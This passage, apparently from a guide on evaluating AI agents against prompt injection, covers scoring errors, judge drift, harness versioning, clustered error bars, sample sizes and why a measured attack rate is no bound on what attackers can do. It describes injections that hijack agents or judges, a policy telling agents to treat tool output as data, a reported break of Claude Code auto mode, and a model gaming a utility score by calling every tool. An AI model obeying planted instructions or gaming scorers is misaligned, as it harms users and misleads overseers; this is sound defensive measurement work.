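Shaw's study also has the clearest measurement of a scoring error. In the injection benchmark it covers, the agent can read and send email, read and write files, and query a database. The original scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, but user tasks often need the same tools. If the user wants a list of suppliers and the attacker wants their bank details, both require a database query, so the scorer marks the agent as hijacked even if it ignores the injection.

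Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs, this time checking what the agent had put into each tool call. Successes fell from 56 to 3, and the attack success rate (ASR) from 21.7% to 1.2%. The runs were identical, so the change in scoring caused the whole drop.

The paper's more dramatic figure, a fall in the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B from 62.8% under the old harness to 0% under the new one, is weaker evidence. The old harness failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts because it inserted a text only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. In those 39 cases, the agent saw whatever the default environment contained. The new run therefore changed the attacks as well as the scorer, and the two effects can't be separated.

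A harness can check that each attack can reach the agent and be carried out before any model runs. Shaw's harness won't start if the injection's location doesn't exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent there, or if the attacker's goal needs a tool the agent doesn't have. It also logs whether the agent opened the planted content, which Llama 3.1 8B did in 41 of the 43 attacks. Without that log, a 0% attack success rate could mean that the agent never saw the attacks.

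Shaw's harness still has a version of the old fault in its utility scoring, because it counts a user's task as complete if the agent called every required tool, whatever arguments it passed. Agent Security Bench has a similar rule, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a perfect utility score on it by calling every available tool at every step.

AgentDojo's checks on the environment's state avoid most of these problems, but some have needed repairs. Before version 0.1.15, the check for one Workspace goal could miss a successful attack in some edge cases, so fixing it could only raise ASR. Version 0.1.21 fixed several more checks after seven bug reports. The release notes list both sets of changes under bug fixes and "None" under breaking changes, so a developer who only looks for breaking changes would miss them.

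Some attacks don't change the environment, so the scorer has to examine the agent's reply. For example, one of AgentDojo's Travel goals is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. The simplest check is a string match for the hotel's name and some words of praise. But if an agent quotes the planted text to warn the user about it, the string match would count the warning as a successful attack.

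This error can reverse the result of an upgrade. Suppose the old model follows the injected instructions in 12 of 200 such attacks and never warns anyone, for an ASR of 6%. The new model follows them in 4, but quotes the planted text in 20 warnings. The scorer finds 24 matches and reports 12% instead of 2%. String matching also misses successes, for instance when the agent praises the hotel in other words or another language. When ASR is low, a person can read every match in an afternoon, along with a sample of the replies that didn't match. Choosing goals that require a tool call with particular contents is better still, since a warning to the user won't produce that call.

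**Model judges.** For goals such as slanting a summary, a language model may be the only practical scorer. Besides the risk that the injection hijacks the judge too, judges make ordinary mistakes, and those mistakes distort ASR in a predictable way. If the true ASR is *p*, the judge recognises a share *s* of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of failed attacks, then

measured ASR = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

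With a true ASR of 5%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 2%, the measured ASR is 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%. If the provider then updates the judge and *f* rises to 5%, the measured ASR rises to 9.3%, although the agent hasn't changed. When real successes are rare, a small rise in the false-alarm rate has a large effect because there are so many failed attacks to misjudge.

A team can pin the judge to a dated snapshot, as it does with the agent. It should also check which model did the judging. A sample entry in Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* describes a fix to how the software selects the judge for StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and the fix came with a new version number. To detect drift, the team can label about 150 transcripts by hand and have the judge rescore them with every run. Before the provider retires the judge, the team can have the old and new judges score the same stored transcripts.

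Stored transcripts also made Shaw's rescoring possible. The scorer is one of the few parts of a harness that a team can replace after a run, provided the team kept every tool call with its contents and results, the agent's final reply, the defence's decisions and the state of the environment. Rescoring cannot produce a result for an attack that the agent never received.

### One GPT-4o snapshot, two harnesses

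The page for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a port of the benchmark to the UK institute's Inspect software, sets results from the port beside those from the original package, for undefended models facing the same standard attack:

| | Original leaderboard | Inspect port |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 snapshot), ASR | 47.69% | 31.4% ± 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, benign utility | 69.07% | 68.8% ± 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ASR | 7.31% | 8.5% ± 0.9 |
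| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, benign utility | 88.66% | 83.3% ± 3.8 |
| Date of runs | June 2024 (GPT-4o), February 2025 (Claude) | June 2025 |

The lead of Claude over GPT-4o is 40 points in one column and 23 in the other.

Chance can explain the Claude gap but not the GPT-4o one. The port's ± values match one standard error, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues print 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. When both are converted to standard errors, the GPT-4o gap is more than six standard errors and the Claude gap is less than one. Many cases share a task or an attacker's goal, so the true uncertainty is larger, but hardly large enough to explain a 16-point gap.

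The port's page lists three differences: the port runs all tasks at version 1.2.1, leaves out the example defences, and uses Inspect to handle the agent loop and tool calls. Neither column uses any defences, so of these differences only the task version and the agent loop could matter here.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) fixed bugs in its own copy of AgentDojo, removed some low-quality tasks and added Workspace goals involving mass data theft, according to its *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Most of the fixes and all of the new Workspace goals were later added to the original package. The port has eight more Workspace goals than the 2024 paper and one fewer Slack user task. Its comparison leaves out a further set of tasks with terminal access. By those counts, the port has 944 cases, compared with 629 in the paper and 949 in *SecOPD*, which also used version 1.2.1.

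The new cases alone could explain the difference between the leaderboard's ASR for GPT-4o and the port's. The leaderboard's figures correspond to 300 successes in 629 cases, and the port's to about 296 in 944, so the number of successes barely changed while the number of cases grew by half. If GPT-4o behaved exactly as before on the old cases and resisted all 320 new Workspace cases, its ASR would be almost exactly 31.4%. It seems unlikely that all 320 attacks failed, but the totals don't rule it out.

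Claude's 7.31% ASR on the leaderboard corresponds to 46 successful attacks in 629 cases. In the port, about 80 attacks succeeded. If the new cases were simply too hard for any attack to succeed, the count should have stayed at 46 and the ASR should have dropped to about 5%. Either some new attacks succeeded against Claude but not against GPT-4o, or the new loop and the bug fixes changed results on the old cases. The published totals don't show which explanation is right.

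GPT-4o completed 67 of 97 ordinary tasks in the original and 66 of 96 in the port, which counts against the idea that the port's loop makes the agent less capable in general and so less able to carry out attacks. The loop could still have a subtler effect, for example through a different system prompt or a different way of presenting tool output. A wrong model name in the attack text could also matter, since it lowered ASR by 22 points in the 2024 experiments, more than the whole gap, but there is no sign of one on the port's page.

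Two checks would explain most of the gap between 47.69% and 31.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues published their transcripts, so anyone with the port's logs could compare the shared cases one by one without running a model. The second check is to run the original package at task version 1.2.1. The difference between that result and 47.69% would mostly reflect the tasks, and its difference from 31.4% would mostly reflect the loop. Running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, so the larger set would have cost a little over $50.

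### A version number for comparability

The port's figures date from before Inspect Evals had a way to mark this kind of change. Since February 2026, each of its more than 200 tests has had a version such as 3-A, in a scheme that *Task Versioning* calls N-X. The number N, the comparability version, goes up whenever an edit could change a model's results. Such edits include changes to scoring, data, prompts or parameters, and bug fixes that affect results. The letter X, which covers how users call the test, advances when a developer renames a parameter, so that old commands fail, or adds one that older versions don't recognise.

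The number and the letter advance independently and never go back. A scoring fix moves a test from 1-C to 2-C. If the same edit also renames a parameter, the test moves from 1-C to 2-D instead. A model's results at 3-A and 3-B should be comparable, but its results at 3-B and 4-B may not be.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter machine-learning competitions, to illustrate the problem. On 26 February 2026, the benchmark moved from version 3-A to 4-B, and the time limit for each competition rose to six minutes. The update didn't change the competitions or scoring rules, but an agent with more time may submit better work. If a team tested GPT-4o before the update and GPT-5 after it, the longer limit could account for some or all of the improvement.

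In Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, GPT-4o produced valid submissions in 91% of competitions at both versions, but won medals in 18% at 3-A and 32% at 4-B. The page attributes the lower scores at 3-A to the shorter limit. That's plausible, but the standard errors are 8 and 10 points, so the difference could also be chance. The new version number was right either way, because N marks edits that *could* change scores, whether or not anyone has shown that they did.

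In Inspect's logs, the field `task_version` holds N alone. The full version is under `metadata`, as `full_task_version`, and the versions of the software packages are under `packages`. To go back to an older version:

1. Find the version in the changelog of the test's README file, along with the one that replaced it.
2. Search the code's history for the commit (saved change) that introduced the replacement. For MLE-bench, `git log -S '"4-B"' -p -- src/inspect_evals/mle_bench/eval.yaml` finds it.
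3. Install the package from the commit just before that one. If a published release has the right version, `pip install "inspect-evals[mle_bench]==<older_version>"` is enough.
4. Load the test and print `task.version` and `task.metadata` to confirm that they show 3 and 3-A.

Developers kept version numbers in the Python files before the February change, so a search for older versions has to include those files. The AgentDojo port is now at version 2-A, and its only changelog entry records the move to the new scheme. Anyone repeating the 31.4% run would need to find the code as it stood in June 2025.

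N covers only the test's own code in `inspect_evals`. Inspect itself, a separate package called `inspect_ai`, handles the port's agent loop, so an Inspect update could change the loop without changing N unless a maintainer noticed and raised it. Two logs with the same N are therefore comparable only if their `inspect_ai` versions also match, or if someone has checked that the differences don't matter.

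The package's version number is no substitute for a commit hash. Inspect Evals uses major, minor and patch releases, and it classes fixes to scorers and data loading as patches, which developers tend to install without much thought. AgentDojo's numbering has also had errors, which a commit hash would avoid. Its release list shows 0.1.22 twice and has a release labelled 1.1.23 between 0.1.22 and 0.1.24.

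A team with its own harness can copy the N-X scheme in a few lines of code. The hard part is remembering to raise N, because people who edit a prompt or a timeout rarely think of it as changing the test. An automatic check can help by rejecting any edit to the prompt, tools, limits or scorer that neither raises N nor includes a written reason why scores can't change. When N goes up, the team has to rerun the old model on the new version or run the new model on the old version before comparing results.

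### A sample run record

The harness should write each run's record automatically, since people forget settings and copy them wrongly. Shaw's software saves the model, defence, corpus hash, code commit, package versions and time of every run. The invented record below adds the other settings that can change ASR. Before crediting a model upgrade with a lower ASR, the team can check the two runs' records line by line for differences besides the model and the date.

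| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 2026-09-14-03, started 09:20 UTC |
| Corpus | Version 3, manifest hash 7c1e… |
| Comparability version | 4-B |
| Model requested | assistant-large-2026-08-20 |
| Model named in the provider's replies | assistant-large-2026-08-20 |
| System prompt | Production prompt, hash 4be0… |
| Tools | 14 tools, hash of descriptions e52a… |
| Permissions | Read, draft and send email; read files; no deletion |
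| Trusted inputs | System prompt and user's request only |
| Agent loop | In-house code, commit a91f3c2 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, at most 4,000 output tokens per turn |
| Reasoning | Thinking on, budget of 8,000 tokens |
| Limits | 30 turns and 10 minutes per attempt |
| Retries | Up to 3 after a network error; none after a refusal or filter block |
| Packages | Hash of the full list of installed versions, 90d7… |
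| Defence | Input detector, snapshot of 2 May 2026 |
| Defence threshold | 0.80, which blocks 1% of harmless controls |
| Scorer | State checks, commit 5d08e1b, for 108 scenarios; model judge for 12 |
| Judge | judge-small-2026-03-11; agreed with 147 of 150 hand-labelled transcripts |
| Attempts | 120 scenarios × 10 = 1,200 |
| Errors | 6 timeouts, which count as failed attacks; 3 attempts without a result after all retries |
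| Delivery | Agent opened the planted content in 1,164 attempts |
| Transcripts | Complete set in restricted storage, archive hash b36f… |

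## Taking the baseline measurement

A baseline takes four runs: the agent with and without the defence, each with and without attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a full set. Beam is an open-weight language model, and Reflection AI supplies it with an agent harness called Mirror. The defence is a short policy in Mirror's prompt that instructs the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. For the test, which the company calls MirrorDojo, it ran AgentDojo's tasks and standard attack inside Mirror:

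| Attacks | Policy | User tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 87.6% | – |
| No | On | 86.6% | – |
| Yes | Off | 86.9% | 3.1% |
| Yes | On | 88.6% | 0.3% |

With the policy on, ASR fell by 2.8 points and benign utility by 1.0 point. A team should report both differences alongside the rates themselves, because the differences depend heavily on the starting rates. For Inkling 1T, a much more vulnerable model, the same policy cut ASR from 43.4% to 1.1% and left benign utility unchanged. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ASR was 0.0% with or without the policy, and benign utility fell by 2.1 points. The policy may still protect that model against stronger attacks than the ones in this corpus.

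The team can also apply the attacker-goal check to the runs without attacks, to see how often the goal is met without an injection. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, reports that in a paper-review task the model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time with no injection present. If an attacker wants a favourable verdict, for instance, the model may sometimes reach one anyway. An ASR of 5% on such a task would mean that the injection added only about two percentage points.

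### Low ASR from an agent that does nothing

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but does no useful work. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing attacks and defences, therefore gives the defender two objectives, to keep the agent useful on clean inputs and to limit the damage on contaminated ones.

A weak agent can also look safe, as Command-R+ did in the 2024 AgentDojo comparison. In the MirrorDojo test without the policy, Nemotron 3 Ultra had an ASR of 1.2%, lower than Beam's 3.1%. But it completed only 60.8% of the clean tasks, and only 21.7% in a second test that Reflection AI based on another benchmark, AgentDyn. The company notes that Nemotron's low ASR is partly due to the agent not acting at all. Reporting ASR a second time, using only the user tasks that the agent completes without an attack, partly corrects for this,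 but the attacker's goal may still be harder than the user's task.

Recording refusals separately also helps. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections in agents, a model judge rated attacks successful in 19.6% of runs on average. No model refused more than 1.0% of the time, so explicit refusals explain very few of the failed attacks.

### An interval for a single rate

Suppose *n* independent cases each end in success or failure, and the share of successes is *p*. The standard error, which measures how much that share would typically vary from sample to sample, is

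SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error (SE) beside every score. For a measured rate *p*, the interval *p* ± 1.96 × SE contains the true rate about 95% of the time, as long as the sample is large and *p* isn't too close to 0% or 100%.

Beam's benign utility of 87.6% comes from 97 tasks, so its standard error is 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 4.8 points here, so the measured drop of 1.0 point with the policy on is compatible with anything from a loss of about ten points to a gain of about eight. The drop amounts to one task, as the agent completed 84 with the policy and 85 without it. Both runs used the same tasks, so a paired test of the kind used after a model upgrade would narrow the range, but one task is still very little evidence. Reflection AI also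 ran its general capability tests with the policy on and saw no degradation, which is better evidence that the policy does little to reduce utility.

Many baselines have far more attacked cases than benign tasks, because attacked cases are easy to multiply by pairing tasks with attack goals. A team that wants to detect a small loss of usefulness needs more benign tasks and several runs of each.

The simple interval fails when successes are rare. In Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 with the company's strongest safeguards gave way in one scenario of 129. The simple formula puts the true rate between −0.7% and 2.3%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by trying every possible true rate and keeping those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. The result is

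(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For one scenario in 129, it runs from 0.1% to 4.3%. (It also gives a usable answer for zero successes.)

The same test without safeguards gives a more typical example. Anthropic reports that attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%, when Claude Opus 5 used extended thinking. The Wilson interval runs from 4.8% to 14.6%. With thinking off, attackers broke 15 scenarios, for an interval of 7.2% to 18.3%. These intervals overlap so much that the results are poor evidence of a difference between the settings.

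### Ten attempts at one scenario

Anthropic made ten attempts at each scenario, and 3.70% of the roughly 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 with thinking succeeded. If every attempt were independent, the standard error would be 0.53 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 2.7% to 4.7%.

The attempts weren't independent. About 48 of them succeeded, all in the same 11 scenarios, which averaged more than four successes in ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 3.7% chance of success, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success. Once an attempt at a scenario has succeeded, another is likely to succeed too, so it adds little information about how vulnerable the agent is in other scenarios.

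Clustered standard errors deal with this. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for how far results in the same group rise and fall together. When every scenario has the same number of attempts, there is a shortcut:

1. Work out the success rate for each scenario separately.
2. Take the standard deviation of those rates.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of scenarios.

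Anthropic's totals put bounds on the clustered standard error, even though they don't include the count for each scenario. If the 48 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 11 scenarios, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. If they were spread as unevenly as possible (four scenarios where every attempt succeeded, one with two successes and six with one each), it would be about 1.5. The 95% interval is therefore at least as wide as 1.6% to 5.8%, which is roughly double the width of the naive interval. The 1,290 attempts carry about as much information as 150 to 310 independent ones.

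Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 is more extreme. It consisted of 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. Without thinking or safeguards, 0.39% succeeded, all in a single scenario. The naive standard error is 0.12 points, but clustering by scenario raises it to about 0.4, as large as the rate itself. Even that is probably too small, with only 14 scenarios. When Anthropic added its probes, which inspect tool results for injections, ASR rose to 0.43%. Anthropic points out that this is one extra success and treats it as noise.

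Cases can be grouped by user task or attacker goal as well as by scenario. The 949 attacked cases in the MirrorDojo test, which uses AgentDojo version 1.2.2, combine 97 user tasks with 35 attacker goals. An agent that is prone to one of those goals may fail on every task paired with that goal. A team can calculate the standard error once with cases grouped by task and once by goal, then report the larger figure and the number of groups. Near-copies of an attack text also belong in one group, because an agent that fails on one may fail on the others.

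Published intervals often ignore grouping. For tool-using agents, Dziemian and colleagues give an ASR of 4.82% with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts, but all the attempts came from at most 18 scenarios. On DROP, an ordinary reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered standard errors from a table of individual results.

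### Success within k attempts

The rate within *k* attempts, which is the average of 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) over all scenarios, uses the same per-scenario counts.

The shortcut 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose each attempt at a scenario has a 10% chance of success, so an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If a team makes ten attempts, its estimate will average 49% with the shortcut and 65% with the combinatorial formula. The combinatorial formula can't be used for a *k* larger than the number of attempts made.

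The formula also assumes that the order of attempts doesn't matter, which is reasonable for a fixed corpus but not for an attacker who learns from each failure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) therefore keeps the order and counts a scenario as resisting *k* attempts only if none of the first *k* succeeds.

A team must also say whether the *k* attempts are different attack texts or one text sent repeatedly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares the two for a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a type of attack that worked about half the time. At least one of ten independent attempts succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% when the attacker sent the same prompt ten times, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. The experiment was small and the two intervals overlap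 slightly, but clustering would produce a difference in that direction.

Comparing a small *k* with a large one gives a rough idea of how widely an agent's weaknesses are spread. On the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within *k* attempts. The last column below is what the rate at *k* = 15 would be if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed:

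| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 15 | *k* = 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three models have a lower attack success rate at *k* = 15 than independent attempts would give, which suggests that successes are concentrated in some scenarios. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures could arise if one attack in seven succeeded in about six of the 28 scenarios and none succeeded in the other 22, though many other patterns would also fit. Opus 5's lead over Sol also depends on *k*, falling from about fifteenfold for one attempt to tenfold for 15.

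The strength of this evidence depends on how the benchmark computes its figures, and Anthropic explains what *k* means but doesn't give the formula. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks, or about 40 per scenario, so *k* = 15 presumably means 15 different attacks from one scenario's set. If each attack ran once, Opus 5's 0.2% would be about two successful attacks, far too few to reveal any pattern, and Sol's 3.1% would be about 35. If those 35 were spread evenly over the scenarios, the rate at *k* = 15 would be about 43%, more than double the reported 20.0%. The evidence that successful attacks are concentrated in certain scenarios is therefore fairly good for Sol and weak for Opus 5.

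The comparison can help a product team decide what to repair. Suppose two agents both have an ASR of 3% for one attempt. If the first agent's ASR rises to 37% within 15 attempts, it is slightly vulnerable in almost every scenario and probably needs a better general defence. If the second agent's ASR rises only to 5%, one or two scenarios account for most of its failures, and the team may be able to fix them by restricting a single tool.

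The most useful *k* depends on how robust the agents are. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper behind the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, one attempt broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% against most models, so a larger *k* could no longer separate them. For agents as robust as Opus 5, by contrast, the rate for one attempt is uninformative. The team should choose its values of *k* before seeing the results, or it will be free to pick whichever makes the defence look best.

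### How many cases

The number of cases determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose two runs use separate sets of independent cases, and their true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number each run needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 2% from 4%, the sum is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384)/0.0004, or roughly 1,140 cases per run. Halving ASR becomes harder to demonstrate as ASR gets lower:

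| Change in ASR | Independent cases per run |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,320 |

Miller reaches a similar size by a different method. In a worked example with two invented models that answer the same questions, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

Those figures are for independent cases, and clustering raises them considerably. If attempts clustered as strongly as in Opus 5's browser test, matching 1,140 independent cases would take between 4,700 and 9,700 attempts, or 470 to 970 scenarios at ten attempts each. Making more attempts at the same scenarios is no substitute for adding scenarios. Going from ten to 100 attempts at each of the 129 browser scenarios would, at best, increase the equivalent number of independent attempts from about 310 to about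 365.

Few product teams can write 500 good scenarios. With 120 scenarios and one attempt at each, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 10% to about 23%, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Pairing the results by scenario makes small rises easier to detect, sometimes much easier, but the team should still work out the smallest change it can reliably detect before the first run. If the team would withdraw the product over a five-point rise, a test that can reliably detect only rises of 13 points or more isn't adequate.

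### Running the same corpus again

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can give different outputs for the same case, from data noise, which arises because the test contains one set of cases rather than another, equally good set. Someone who cares only about those particular cases can ignore data noise, but Wang thinks this is rarely appropriate because an evaluation usually stands for some broader ability.

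A pinned corpus needs two error bars because it serves two purposes. The prediction noise is enough to judge whether ASR on these exact scenarios has changed since the baseline. Judging whether the agent has become more resistant to attacks of this general kind also requires the data noise. For Opus 5's browser result, the standard error for rerunning the same 129 scenarios is 0.2 to 0.4 points, assuming each scenario's observed rate is its true rate. The naive standard error of 0.53 points is too large for that comparison, but too small for a fresh set of comparable scenarios, where the clustered standard error is 1.1 to 1.5 points.

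Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate prediction noise, partly because this changes the behaviour being measured. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word or piece of a word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. If the whole outcome depended on one such choice, an attack with a 40% chance of success would never work at temperature zero, and one with a 60% chance always would. Neither result would match the attack's success rate in a product that runs at a higher temperature.

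Miller also shows that the change can make the overall estimate worse. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions, the variance between questions is 1/12, and rerunning them cannot remove it. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%, and this variance triples to 1/4.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical runs either. A server's rounding errors can depend on the order in which it adds numbers, which can change with the number of other requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In an agent, that word might lead to a different tool call, after which the two runs have little in common. Wang adds that lowering the temperature or fixing the random seed removes noise only between runs of exactly the same model, so neither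 helps when comparing results before and after an upgrade.

It is better to test at the product's own temperature and average over repeated attempts. The team can also run the whole undefended baseline twice, a few days apart, before using it. If the two results differ by much more than prediction noise would explain, something outside the run record is probably changing, such as the provider's software or a tool that fetches live data.

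### Failed runs and missing results

Some attempts will end without a usable result, even after any retries. In a separate test, where a simulated malicious user pressed agents to do harm, Reflection AI excluded conversations that the judge refused to score and those in which the simulated user took fewer than two turns. It reports that these made up less than 5% of the total.

Even 5% of results missing can distort the ASR when successes are rare. Suppose 24 of 1,200 attempts succeed and 60 have no result. Dropping the 60 gives an ASR of 2.1%. If all 60 were failures, the ASR would be 2.0%, and if all were successes, it would be 7.0%. These extremes are unlikely, but missing results are seldom a random sample. A judge model might refuse to score the very transcripts in which the agent did something alarming. The team should read the unscored transcripts and label them by hand, and publish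 both extremes if many results are still missing.

Groups of cases can also be missing for one system and not another. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, three models weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios because they couldn't read images. GPT-5.1 was added only for the second wave, and an outage interrupted the attacks on Meta SecAlign. These gaps can change a model's overall rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, so it would have looked safer overall if it couldn't read images. Comparisons between systems should use only the cases that all of them were tested on.

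The same problem can arise if the four baseline runs take place one after another. If the undefended agent runs on Monday and the defended one on Friday, an outage or an unannounced change by the provider may affect only one of them. The team can avoid this by running each block of cases under all four conditions before starting the next.

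## Why the result is a measured rate and not a limit on what attackers can do

If a team reports an ASR of 2% with a 95% interval that ends at 4%, that interval applies only to attacks like the ones in the corpus. An attacker can use others, so 4% is not the most an attacker could achieve, though a reader may take it that way.

### An average and a maximum

Let an attack be a text together with the scenario where someone plants it, and let *s*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds in one attempt on a given system. The per-attempt ASR on a corpus estimates the average of *s* over the attacks in it. Security depends on a different number, the highest value of *s* among all the attacks an opponent could come up with. Call it *M*. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, and the corpus is only part of what an opponent could try, so

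average *s* in the corpus ≤ highest *s* in the corpus ≤ *M*.

Testing a fixed corpus can therefore put a lower bound on *M* but not an upper one. If one attack in the corpus works 60% of the time, *M* is at least 60%, however badly the others do. If every attack in the corpus fails, *M* could still be as high as 100%, because a text that nobody tried might work every time.

The average can also hide a reliable attack in the corpus. An ASR of 1% on 100 attacks may mean that 99 never work and one always does. Anyone who tries all 100 will find that attack and can then break the agent every time.

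Averages from real tests can mislead in the same way. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with one prompt-level defence. That figure averages over experts, beginners and people who may have sent the same thing repeatedly, whereas a real attacker would start from the text that worked.

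If a team wants to use the success rate of its most successful attack as a lower bound on *M*, it should run that attack again and quote only the results of the new attempts. The original rate may be high by chance. If 100 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and the team tries each one ten times, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will succeed four times or more.

### What more cases can't fix

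Suppose a share *w* of the attacks that an agent meets in use resemble the corpus and succeed at rate *p*, while the rest succeed at rate *r*. The agent's real ASR is

*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *r*.

Adding cases to the corpus reduces the sampling error in *p* but not the uncertainty in *r* or *w*. If *p* = 0.4%, *w* = 95% and *r* = 60%, the real ASR is 3.4%, more than eight times the measured one. A million more cases of the same kind would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise.

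Most tests have some version of this problem, but in security *w* also changes in response to *r*. Attackers choose and share texts that work, so *w* can fall quickly once someone finds an attack outside the corpus. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker, describes testing with a fixed corpus as measuring robustness to "a frozen distribution", which an adaptive adversary has no reason to stay within.

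### No successes in 720 attempts

When no attack succeeds, a team can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean run became implausible. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For all but very small *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Independent attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit |
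|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A prominent zero appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks each action of the company's coding agent, so the user doesn't have to, and probes scan what the tools return for injections. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test it in July 2026. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A success would have meant irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. (The published percentages fit 720 attempts per model.)

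If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit for each model would be 0.42%. But attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, and if all ten always do, there are only 72 independent results and the limit is 4.1%. Testing three models doesn't help, since they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

Neither figure limits the share of scenarios that have a weakness. Suppose a share *v* of scenarios has a weakness that works with probability *s* on each attempt. Ten attempts find it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰, so if testing finds nothing in 72 scenarios, *v* × (1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰) is at most 4.1%. This means *v* is at most 4.1% for a weakness that always works, 6.3% for one that works one time in ten, and 43% for one that works one time in a hundred. The last case matters if an attacker can send hundreds of emails.

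These limits apply only to scenarios like the 72, or roughly to what Trajectory Labs would have written if it had carried on in the same way. It had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and delivered them through its own browser tools, without the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, says the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in late August that he had broken auto mode with an attack outside the set. In three sets of five runs, it succeeded three, three and four times. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection. The attack therefore counts against auto mode as a safeguard more than against the measured injection rate.

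The zero is also very weak evidence of what auto mode contributed. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, the average ASR for Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have prevented at most two. The same scenarios were much more informative about OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded with full access, compared with 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Codex's own automatic review.

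### Static and adaptive tests of the same defences

Several teams have tried to measure how far *M* can lie above a static ASR by attacking published defences again with methods that adapt after each failure.

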